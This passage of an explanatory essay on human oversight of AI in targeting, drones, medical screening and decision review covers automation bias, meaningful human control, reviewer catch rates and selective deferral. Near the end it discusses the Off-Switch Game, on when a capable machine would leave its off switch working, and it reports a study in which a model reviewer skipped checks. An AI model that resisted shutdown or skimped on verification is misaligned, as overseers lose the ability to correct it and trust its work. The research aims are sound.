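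If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff showed automation bias by taking the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the targets had been checked. But the mistake was in the data before any AI used them, and a rushed team with paper files could have made the same mistake. AI's most likely contribution was to let planners prepare more targets than anyone had time to verify. A better program might even have helped. A Bloomberg News article on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine mentions experts who favour automatic checks of targets against public maps. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with the tool says it has already found some.

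In the same article, the Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That was probably true at Minab. A person may have approved the strike in good faith based on the information they were shown, which would matter in judging that person but not the process. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime.

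### Drones that finish an attack alone

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. In Ukraine, that danger includes attacks that continue after the operator loses contact with the weapon. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Jamming can cut the link, as can hills and buildings when the drone descends, so pilots often lose control just before impact.

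Manufacturers on both sides therefore fit some drones with a small computer that can complete the approach. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the video. The software then follows the target and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that such technology could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Independent researchers can't easily check these figures.

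By the time the link fails, the pilot has decided that the object is a lawful target, that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable and that this is the moment to attack. The software controls only the flight path, so the drone resembles a guided missile more than the Harpy, which picks its own target. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, from November 2026, describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. For drones with this software, a human does choose the target, but the last seconds of flight may not be under remote control.

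At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in 72. In that time a family may drive up beside the target, a soldier may drop his weapon, or the software may switch to a similar vehicle. The F-15E crew over Kosovo turned their bomb away, but a drone pilot can do that only while his link works. Without it, he may never find out what the drone hit. An older drone that loses its link is also dangerous, because it may crash anywhere with a live warhead. The software could therefore reduce stray explosions but make some attacks impossible to call off.

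The pilot's approval means more when he marks the target from close by, with a clear picture and few civilians around. If the drone lost both the link and that target and then began searching for a new one, he would have approved only the type of target and perhaps the area.

### Deadlines, quotas and missing records

| Case | What the person deciding had to go on | Time | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
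| *Vincennes* | Reports of a diving F-14; correct readings on nearby screens | Under a minute | Yes, but the rules favoured firing |
| Patriot and the Tornado | The computer's classification of an incoming missile | About a minute | Yes, against their training |
| Lavender, as officers described it | The program's mark and the target's sex | About 20 seconds | Formally, with little basis for it |
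| Minab | A database entry that was years out of date | Not public | Probably, but the pace discouraged it |
| Drone with autonomous final approach | Live video until the link fails | Depends on the attack | Only until the link fails |

The need for speed only partly explains these cases. Rogers and the Patriot crew had a minute because something was flying towards them. The building in Minab could not move, and the American government chose when the war would start. In three eight-hour days, 42 analysts could spend an hour checking each of 1,000 targets. Commanders may have good reasons to strike many targets at once, such as surprise, but they are then choosing to give each target less time. Some decisions in Gaza were urgent because suspected fighters moved, but that hardly explains approving dozens of names a day at 20 seconds each.

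Software that produces targets faster makes this choice more tempting, because the number of people checking them doesn't automatically grow. Everyone can see the delay when an approver slows down, but a mistake may not come to light for months, if ever. The crew of the *Vincennes* had a similar incentive, because the Navy had punished a captain for holding fire. The Navy later punished nobody for shooting down an airliner.

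Secrecy makes it hard to say how typical these cases are. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and the published *Vincennes* report omits most of the rules of engagement. Four years after the shootdown, Crowe acknowledged on television that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters when it fired. For Minab, the public doesn't know who approved the target, what was on that person's screen or how long they looked at it, although Maven's records might show some of this. Israel has not released data on how long its officers spent on each name, and neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes data on what its drones hit after losing contact.

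These cases are also known mainly because something went wrong or someone leaked. When an approver stops a wrongful attack, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry, so the record probably makes human approval look worse than it is. Figures on how often approvers reject targets would help correct this, but armed forces don't publish them. An officer who rejects one proposed target in five is probably checking something. If he rejects one in 5,000, either the proposals are extremely good or he is hardly checking, and outsiders can't tell which.

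## What makes human control more than a formality?

By his own account, the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was a human in the loop, because he authorised the strikes. People who want to rule out this kind of approval usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on reviewing new weapons.

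Article 36's *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) compares what British ministers told Parliament with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. Ministers promised that weapons would always be under human control. In the note, the ministry described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and considered this legal if the aircraft could properly assess the principles of the law of war. Both positions can be sincere if human control means only that somebody sets a few limits on the weapon's mission, which is true of even a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 did not think that was enough.

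Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each attack, with at least three requirements. The people planning the attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why the system proposed a particular target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who judged the information and carried out the attack must answer for the results. The Lavender officer took a positive action, and a court could in principle hold him to account, but he knew almost nothing about why the program had picked a name. Article 36 (2015) later said that control had to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's instruction.

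In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) made the same point about a "fire" button and listed what gives people control over technology in general. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should know what outcome they want, how the machine works and where it will operate. Someone should be able to act and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. Roff and Moyes also accepted that where a machine works faster than people can, another machine might intervene. That is a large concession, because a weapon with an automatic cut-out could then pass a test that Article 36 had designed to keep people in charge.

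### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its theory from the debate on free will. The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help an injured stranger, yet be unable to do it. His behaviour doesn't respond to the reason he recognises, so we don't blame him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include any machines through which a person acts, which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

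Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a commander will not attack a target if children are present. The system would have to report children if any were there, and none otherwise. One correct report is not enough, because the system might still have been wrong had the facts been different. For example, one image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

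Tracing requires that at least one person, somewhere between design and use, properly understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person need not be at the controls when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time he hits someone, but we blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fell short on both counts. Its crew wanted to fire at missiles and not at friendly aircraft, but the computer's criteria for a missile were loose enough that a friendly aircraft could meet them. The computer tracked those criteria, as the classifier tracked snow, even on days when only missiles met them. The crew had little time or outside information with which to correct it.

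The tracing problem was that testers knew about the misclassifications, but the crew responsible for deciding whether to fire had not learned of them in training. Investigators can still trace the failure to whoever left the test results out of the training, but for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, identifying who was at fault is not enough. They think users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

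Better identification equipment and tighter criteria would have improved tracking, while better training would mainly have improved tracing. A learned system that responded to all the right reasons, but that nobody understood, would meet only the tracking condition. An erratic weapon would meet only the tracing condition if a commander fully understood it and accepted responsibility for using it anyway.

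The conditions leave difficult questions open. The reasons a system responds to can be a designer's or a legislature's, so it can be under meaningful human control even when its operator disagrees with what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that it can also be under control while pursuing bad goals. And since many systems work by probability, someone has to choose how reliably they must respond to those reasons, which the theory does not specify.

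### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a human supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have the power to change the outcome and access to the facts she needs about the system and the case. She must also have self-control, which she could lose through exhaustion, drink or a seizure, and intentions that fit the role, which means at least that she is willing to make the effort. How much power and knowledge she needs depends on the task.

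The lead pilot who shouted at his unconscious wingman knew what was wrong but could not move the other jet's controls. The Patriot crew could hold fire but lacked the information they needed. Rafaela Vasquez, in Uber's test car, could have braked at any moment but was not watching the road. A supervisor needs all four conditions at once, so doing well on three does not make up for lacking the fourth. If each condition held independently 90 per cent of the time, all four would hold together only about 66 per cent of the time.

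Motivation may depend on having power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash than participants with one. This doesn't show that they caught fewer errors, but a person who thinks the outcome has little to do with her has less reason to look hard for mistakes.

Even an ideal supervisor will miss faults that no single case reveals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework developed at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The framework separates a task from its oversight and divides the oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In a hospital that uses software to read scans, a radiologist who corrects the report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A designer who tracks results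 over many patients and retrains the software when it gets worse provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer can order the retraining if the hospital's legal duties require it.

Suppose the software's error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. A radiologist who reads 20 of its scans in a shift would see an average of 0.2 errors before the rise and 0.6 after, and would probably not notice the change. Someone who audited 1,000 scans would expect about 10 errors before and 30 after, a difference too big to be chance. A regular audit of the database could likewise have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab years before anyone had a strike to approve.

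Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is stricter than the four conditions, because a supervisor can be able, informed, alert and willing and still make results worse by overriding too many correct decisions. They describe three levels of ambition for oversight: people take over when the machine fails, people catch its errors, or, at the hardest level, people and machine together do better than either alone. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

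### Designing the reviewer's job

An organisation can build these ideas into a job. Each measure in the table supports at least one of the four conditions or checks whether they hold, but any of them could be adopted formally and achieve little.

| Measure | What it supports | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Access to the facts | The reviewer waits for the button to unlock |
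| Cap on caseload | Self-control, access to the facts | Managers send the excess to less qualified staff |
| Evidence before recommendation | Access to the facts | The same software selected the evidence |
| Planted test errors | Self-control, willingness to look | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Refusal without penalty | Power, fitting intentions | A refused case goes to another reviewer until someone approves it |
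| Measured catch rates | A check on all four | Reviewers reject more of everything |

A minimum review time does little unless someone also limits the number of cases. If the minimum is ten minutes, one reviewer can review at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, so an organisation whose software proposes 1,000 a day needs 21 reviewers. With fewer reviewers, it must drop some targets or break the rule.

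Some evidence supports slowing down. In a small 2015 experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases when they read scans at their normal speed and in 16 of 60 at twice that speed. It is less clear that enforced waiting helps a reviewer who has nothing to check. More time would have helped the Lavender officer only if he had used it to look at the underlying intelligence.

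Researchers have also tested the order in which people see evidence and advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, which suggests that employers who let staff choose the design may end up with a less effective one.

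In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Asking for the human's opinion first can therefore increase mistaken overrides as well as correct ones. It also does not guarantee independent judgement. In Holbrook's drone experiments, participants identified every target before the robot gave its answer, but still changed their answers in most cases when it disagreed.

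The wording of on-screen advice may matter too. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco suggests that an operator might respond differently if told there is a 95 per cent probability that a target is an enemy than if told there is a 5 per cent probability that it is not. She asks whether the operator really has control if the presentation can decide the outcome.

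As a routine check on screeners, airport software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. These tests address people's tendency to miss rare targets. In a laboratory search task published in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group reduced the problem with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that, in training for a simulated process-control job, people who had experienced machine failures checked later advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures could happen, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

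Planting false targets in a live weapon system to test the people who approve strikes requires a reliable barrier between the approval and the weapon. The separation between test data and live systems can fail, as it did in November 1979, when data from a training scenario got into NORAD's live warning system and looked like a full Soviet attack. Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, so they don't cover the surprises that worry Scharre most.

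The main advantage of testing reviewers with planted errors is that it produces a number. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 74 per cent. An organisation should also count how often she rejects correct proposals, since she could catch every error by rejecting everything. It can publish both figures without publishing a target list.

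Freedom to refuse is harder to create, because a promise not to punish people may not change what they do. Many airlines promise not to penalise pilots for breaking off a landing, yet a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report found that pilots did so in only about 3 per cent of the unstable approaches where company rules called for it. The rate might have been even lower without the promise. Pilots may want to arrive on time, or may think they can still land safely. A military reviewer is likely to feel similar pressure from a commander who wants targets.

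Reviewers can be protected from punishment and still have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias in a simulated cockpit. A sensible rule might therefore require reviewers to justify approvals as well as refusals.

These tests involved scans, meals, luggage and simulators, and no participant had a superior officer waiting for an answer. An army can still use the results to decide which measures to try first and what to count.

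### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his main objections. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he finds no good evidence that they can. A human reviewer then makes a flawed tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it might otherwise have had to abandon, and can "shirk accountability" when the tool causes harm.

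Suppose software wrongly refuses urgent treatment to 5 patients in 100. A hospital would never let it decide alone, but buys it because a nurse will review each refusal. If she catches a fifth of the errors, 4 patients in 100 are still wrongly refused treatment. The nurse has improved the software's results, but if the hospital's own staff would have wrongly refused fewer than 4 in 100, patients would have been better off without the software. Evaluators would not discover this by comparing the software's results with and without the nurse.

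Supporters of oversight can reply that this argument applies only to untested oversight. Green's remedy is consistent with that reply. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case. The evidence for oversight would include measured catch rates.

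Weapons are difficult to review publicly. The campaign group Article 36 complained in 2013 that the British government published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement. A parliamentary committee or an independent inspector with security clearance could examine the figures in private, which would be a weaker check than public review but a stronger one than an assurance that a human is in the loop.

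### Weapons that no one controls at the moment of attack

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) argues that control does not require anyone to watch or approve an attack as it happens. A soldier cannot recall an artillery shell or steer the fragments of a grenade, but he still has control over the weapon because he chooses where, when and on what to use it. Wood thinks the same can be true of a weapon that finds its own targets without a human in the loop.

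Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by engine noise, ground vibrations and radar. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. To avoid attacking bulldozers, its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or release it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also make it switch itself off after an hour, limit its range so that it can't reach a town, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set these rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He argues that people need to be in the policy loop.

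Wood therefore rejects the demand for control over individual attacks, which he calls a ban in disguise because it would outlaw many defences against missiles. Some supporters of the demand openly seek a ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic, says that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee such control. Article 36's original paper was closer to Wood's position than he suggests. It acknowledged that existing anti-missile systems might depend on the operator's understanding of the sensors and on limits of time and place, and criticised Britain for not defining those limits.

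Wood also objects to tracking. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to a temperature he likes, and a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous comes to visit. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason for turning up the heat, yet he still controls it. If he forgets to adjust it, he has used his control carelessly. Likewise, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but not where the bullets land.

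Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the tracking condition applies to Wood and the thermostat together, and that together they fail it when he forgets his visitor. The disagreement is partly about what control is for. Wood's version identifies someone who can answer for the result, which helps with the responsibility gap. People under falling bullets also want someone to be able to prevent the harm, so knowing that the man controlled his gun would not reassure them much.

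Limits set in advance can prevent harm too, but they become less reliable as time passes. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of *T* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*T*/10), or about 10 per cent for one hour, 22 per cent for two and a half hours and 91 per cent for a day. Wood's case is therefore much stronger for a short search of a small area than for a weapon that loiters all afternoon. He agrees that users need more precautions as the distance in time and space grows, and he would probably exclude weapons that keep learning in the field.

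He calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has thought through and decided, and "will-offloading" if the person lets it decide. He argues that someone who releases an autonomous weapon has to consider beforehand what could go wrong, while someone who approves a program's recommendations can do so without thinking. On this view, contrary to the usual ranking of weapons, the anti-tank weapon with no one in the loop may involve more human judgement than Lavender did with an officer approving every strike.

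That seems right about those two cases, but whether people offload their will depends on how they behave as well as on the type of system. An officer who accepts default settings for 50 launches a day has also offloaded his will, while an analyst who studies the evidence before looking at a recommendation has not. Wood assumes throughout that users are competent and act in good faith. The planners of the Minab strike chose a fixed target in advance, as he recommends, but their information was years out of date.

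### Too vague to apply?

If Article 36 and Wood can both claim to defend meaningful human control, the phrase may not mean much. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports complaints that the concept is too abstract to guide people who design or use a system, and that attempts to apply it have diverged.

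Trabucco finds that even Article 36's three requirements add little. The law of war already obliges attackers to gather information. Requiring a positive action gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Accountability comes after the attack, so it can't change what the system does. Her last point overlooks that expecting to answer for the results can change how people act beforehand, which Roff and Moyes give as one purpose of accountability. Trabucco would look for control throughout a weapon's life, including among the developers who set its boundaries and the planners who send it to a particular area.

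Roff and Moyes left the phrase "meaningful human control" open on purpose, so that governments that disagreed about details could start negotiating. Many useful legal standards are also vague. "Reasonable care" does not specify how fast to drive in fog, but courts have clarified it over many cases. Courts see few cases about autonomous weapons, and armed forces keep most of the facts secret, so "meaningful human control" may stay vague for much longer.

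Other researchers have tried to make the concept precise for particular uses. Calvert describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini for "if-then" rules. The "if" part specifies a weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it will operate, and the "then" part specifies the control that people must have. They might confine the weapon to a set area, supervise it throughout or keep all critical decisions for themselves. For automated cars, Calvert and his colleagues have developed a score for how far each person involved, including the driver, can exercise meaningful control. This score can help identify drivers who are legally responsible but have no real chance to act, but finding out how often drivers who do have the chance will take it would require testing them.

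## How much autonomy should a system have in a given task?

An organisation that has measured its reviewers' catch rates can calculate whether having a person review each decision prevents harm. The earlier comparison of errors caught with correct decisions overridden treated all mistakes as equally bad and assumed that review took no time. Neither is usually true when lives are at stake, so the calculation must also include the severity of each kind of mistake and the time review takes.

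### A test for reviewing every case

Let *p* be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong, and *E* the harm of an error that nobody catches. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors. She also overrides a share *v* of the correct decisions, and each wrongful override does harm *V*. Waiting for her does harm *D* per case on average. If the machine acts alone, the expected harm per case is *pE*. With the reviewer it is *p*(1 − *c*)*E* + (1 − *p*)*vV* + *D*. Review therefore lowers expected harm when

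*pcE* > (1 − *p*)*vV* + *D*.

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the harm she adds. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It uses how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how often failures occur.

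Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a machine errs in 1 per cent of cases. A human reviewer catches 60 per cent of its errors but overrides 2 per cent of its correct decisions, and the delay from review does no harm. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer catches 60 errors and wrongly overrides 198 correct decisions. Whether the review helps depends on how much harm those overrides do compared with the harm the 60 errors would have done.

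| Harm of a wrongful override | Errors caught | Harm prevented per case | Harm added per case | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an uncaught error | 60% | 0.006*E* | 0.0198*E* | Adds harm |
| A tenth of an uncaught error | 60% | 0.006*E* | 0.00198*E* | Reduces harm |
| A tenth of an uncaught error | 10% | 0.001*E* | 0.00198*E* | Adds harm |

When a wrongful override is a tenth as bad as an uncaught error, the reviewer has to catch just under 20 per cent of the errors to break even.

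If delay does no harm, the condition becomes *c*/*v* > (1 − *p*)*V*/(*pE*). The left side is the rate at which the reviewer rejects wrong decisions divided by the rate at which she rejects right ones. In the example this ratio is 30, but if the two harms were equal it would need to exceed 99. If the machine also erred only once in 1,000 cases, the ratio would need to exceed 999.

Students working with a computer in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's simulated cockpit did only slightly better than the computer would have done by acting on its own prompts. The computer got about 88 events in 100 right. The students correctly handled 47.5 per cent of the events on which it failed and mishandled 5.7 per cent of those it got right, a ratio of just over 8. If both kinds of error did equal harm, they needed a ratio above 7.3 to improve on the computer. Overall, they handled 88.7 events in 100 correctly,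 compared with 88 for the computer alone.

Missile defence is harder for a reviewer because wrongly stopping a launch can be much worse than allowing a mistaken one. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 were mistakes. Suppose, as in the first section's hypothetical case, that a missile would kill 50 people and a mistaken shot would kill two. At that error rate, a reviewer who caught 60 per cent of the mistaken launches would do more harm than good if she blocked more than about one justified launch in 190. That limit would be less strict for missiles that kill far fewer than 50 people, as many do.

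A reviewer cannot prevent more harm than the machine causes, so if the harm from delay (*D*) is greater than the harm expected from the machine's errors (*pE*), even a perfect reviewer makes things worse. If a doctor took a minute to approve each shock from an implanted defibrillator, roughly seven more patients would die in every 100 real emergencies, and the doctor could prevent only needless shocks, which rarely kill. Longer reviews can also harm people whose cases are waiting for the same reviewer.

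The test covers only the decisions that reach the reviewer. If she approves launches, nobody asks her about a missile that the software failed to recognise. An organisation therefore has to apply the test separately to what the machine does and to what it fails to do.

### Why catch rates may fall as machines improve

As a machine becomes more accurate, its human reviewer may catch a smaller share of its errors. Rare errors are harder to notice, and Bainbridge explained why skills fade when a machine does most of the work. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because engineers tend to fix the obvious failures first, leaving those that look right to people.

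A reviewer with other work to do may also have good reason to check less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who can spend time checking a draft or move on to the next task. She does not check at all if the perceived risk is below a threshold, and above it her checking time rises with the logarithm of the risk. The threshold rises as she gets busier.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar prediction on a language model that reviewed another model's drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check of a draft was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5 per cent. When the researchers told the reviewer that the rate was 2 per cent, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 5 per cent, it checked every line in 54 per cent of them. This shows how checking can drop sharply without any lapse of attention,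 though it is not evidence about how people behave. A human reviewer may stop checking long before she should if her employer counts the minutes she spends and someone else suffers from the errors.

Suppose a better machine errs in 0.1 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Errors fall tenfold, but the harm she prevents falls sixtyfold, from 0.006*E* to 0.0001*E* per case. If she still overrides 2 per cent of correct decisions, she adds as much harm as before. In practice she may also override less, and if she approves everything, she prevents no harm and adds none beyond the delay.

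### Passing on only the uncertain cases

Most decisions a reviewer sees are correct, so it would help to show her only the doubtful ones. In selective deferral, the machine decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and others in 1970. Chow's rule compares the chance of an error with the penalty for passing the case on. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for passing on a case is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the machine decides only when it estimates that its answer is more than 80 per cent likely to be correct.

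The invented machine errs 100 times in 10,000 cases. If it refers 500 cases to the same reviewer, including 80 of the errors, she catches 48 errors and wrongly overrides about eight correct decisions. Assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, that leaves about 60 mistakes, compared with 238 if she reviewed all 10,000 cases. About one in six of the cases she sees is also an error, a higher rate than in the full set, which probably helps her stay alert.

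How confident a system should be before it acts without human review depends on which mistake is worse. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that judges whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. If the reviewer is always right, the software should send a "safe" verdict for review when its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent, but a "too warm" verdict only when that chance is above 33 per cent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise concludes that a single confidence threshold generally won't suit decisions whose errors have different consequences.

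Passing a case to a person helps only if the person does better on it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced "learning to defer", in which the software learns the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as where it is itself unsure. They imagine software that often misses melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these uncertain cases to a doctor, but if the doctor misses even more of them, patients are better off with the software's answer. Madras and colleagues tested their method partly on invented decision-makers, because records of real ones are hard to get. Yu and colleagues state that the reviewer must be more accurate than the machine on the cases it passes on, which on one set of days in their study meant being right about 93 per cent of the time.

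### When the machine is confidently wrong

Selective deferral fails when a machine assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, because the case never reaches a person. If the 500 cases in the example included only 10 of the 100 errors, the reviewer would catch six and wrongly override about 10 correct decisions, so the total number of errors would rise. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the machine's probabilities are wrong.

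Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a machine to decline to decide a case. The case may be ambiguous, like a shadow on a scan that could be a tumour or healthy tissue, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A confidence score can reveal ambiguity, but it may stay high on an unfamiliar case, as it did for the image classifiers that labelled static as animals. Designers can add a separate check that measures how far a case is from the training data. When Yu and colleagues tried their system at ten other river stations, such a check flagged every case for the reviewer to judge. Sending every case to the reviewer was the cheapest policy at eight of those stations, but only if the reviewer never erred and had unlimited time.

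Even that check cannot detect an error in a case that looks familiar. The targeting database listed the school at Minab as a military site, and such an entry may not look unusual to software trained on similar ones. People therefore have to review some of the cases that the machine rates as certain. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits. When the software flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also reviewing some unflagged ones. Reviewing a random sample also shows how often the machine is wrong in cases it rates as certain.

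### One radiologist or two

The Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested a cautious form of selective deferral. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10.

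The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These cancers tend to be aggressive. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 per cent higher than without it.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
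| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI therefore met the trial's standard, but the reduction could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do.

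The benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in detection suggests. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 over the following two years. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes a more favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, though none of these results show whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

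The review test helps explain why the trial could drop the second radiologist for most women. A mammogram with a low score seldom shows cancer, and one radiologist already reads it. A second would find very few more cancers but could still recall healthy women.

Dropping the first radiologist as well would be riskier. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at how this software scored mammograms from women whose outcomes were known. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, the share was only 45.0 per cent with the old version and 44.5 per cent with the new. More than half of the women with interval cancers had scores that would have sent their mammograms to one radiologist in MASAI, though some of these cancers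 were probably not yet visible. The trial had no group screened by the software alone, so it can't show what the remaining radiologist contributed.

Hospitals can also use AI as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement protects the radiologists from automation bias and performed better than conventional reading, but it doesn't reduce their work.

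### When a machine gains by letting a person stop it

Selective deferral assumes that the machine will hand over a decision whenever its designers intended it to. But a more capable machine that works out for itself how to achieve a goal might find that being stopped would interfere with that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

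In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person, where *U* is negative if the action would harm her. The robot aims to benefit her, but it doesn't know *U* because it isn't sure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

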